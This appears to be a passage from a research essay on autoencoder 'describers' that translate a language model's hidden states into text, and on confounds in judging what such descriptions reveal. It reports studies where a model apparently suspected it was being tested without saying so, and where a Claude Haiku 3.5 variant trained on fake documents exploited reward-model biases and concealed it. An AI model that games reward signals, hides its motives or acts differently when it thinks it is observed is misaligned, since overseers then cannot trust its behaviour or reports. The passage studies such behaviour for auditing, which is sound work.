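If the hidden state fits both purposes equally well, the last term determines which one the describer chooses. Suppose that nine out of ten such functions remove a header. A describer that always writes "removes the header" will be right 90 per cent of the time, even if the hidden states contain no information about why anyone wrote the function. Denamganaï's floor would reveal this, because the describer would still be right 90 per cent of the time if it received hidden states from other functions with the same code, so its gain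 would be zero.

This problem affects the most striking results of Fraser-Taliente and colleagues. In 10 of 16 tests of Opus 4.6, more than 5 per cent of transcripts had a description suggesting that the model suspected a test, and in seven of those ten the model never wrote that it suspected one. Rewriting prompts to look more realistic tended to make such descriptions rarer. But D started as a copy of the same model and has probably learned what benchmark questions look like. D could recognise a benchmark question from the hidden state and add the suspicion itself, and a more realistic prompt would make that less likely too.

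Another experiment used a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that had learned from fake documents about an Oxford study of biases in reward models, the systems that score a chat model's answers during training. The model exploited these biases and concealed that it did so. AI agents with an autoencoder could discover this without access to the training data, and some descriptions even named the study. The describer began as a copy of the altered model, so it had also learned about the study. This makes the descriptions weaker evidence that a particular hidden state contained the motive, though they can still show an auditor what the model has learned. Descriptions from autoencoders trained on a later layer didn't mention reward models, however, which suggests that the describer's own knowledge wasn't enough to produce such mentions.

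Denamganaï cites work in which describers often reported their own knowledge instead of the other model's, and in which the text alone was enough to solve existing benchmarks. Studies of purpose should therefore compare the describer with a model that reads only the text, and test it on answers it can't already know, like the secret words in Karvonen and colleagues' test.

For code, researchers could train a model on the fact that functions called `zib` in a certain project discard unreliable first readings, without giving the describer this information. If the describer then mentioned sensors when given a hidden state from `zib(rows)`, the information would have come from that state, provided nothing else in the program revealed it. The researchers could next change "unreliable reading" to "header" in the description, rebuild the hidden state from the edited text and add the difference to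 the model's hidden state. When asked about a table with no header, the model should then describe the missing first row as a bug.
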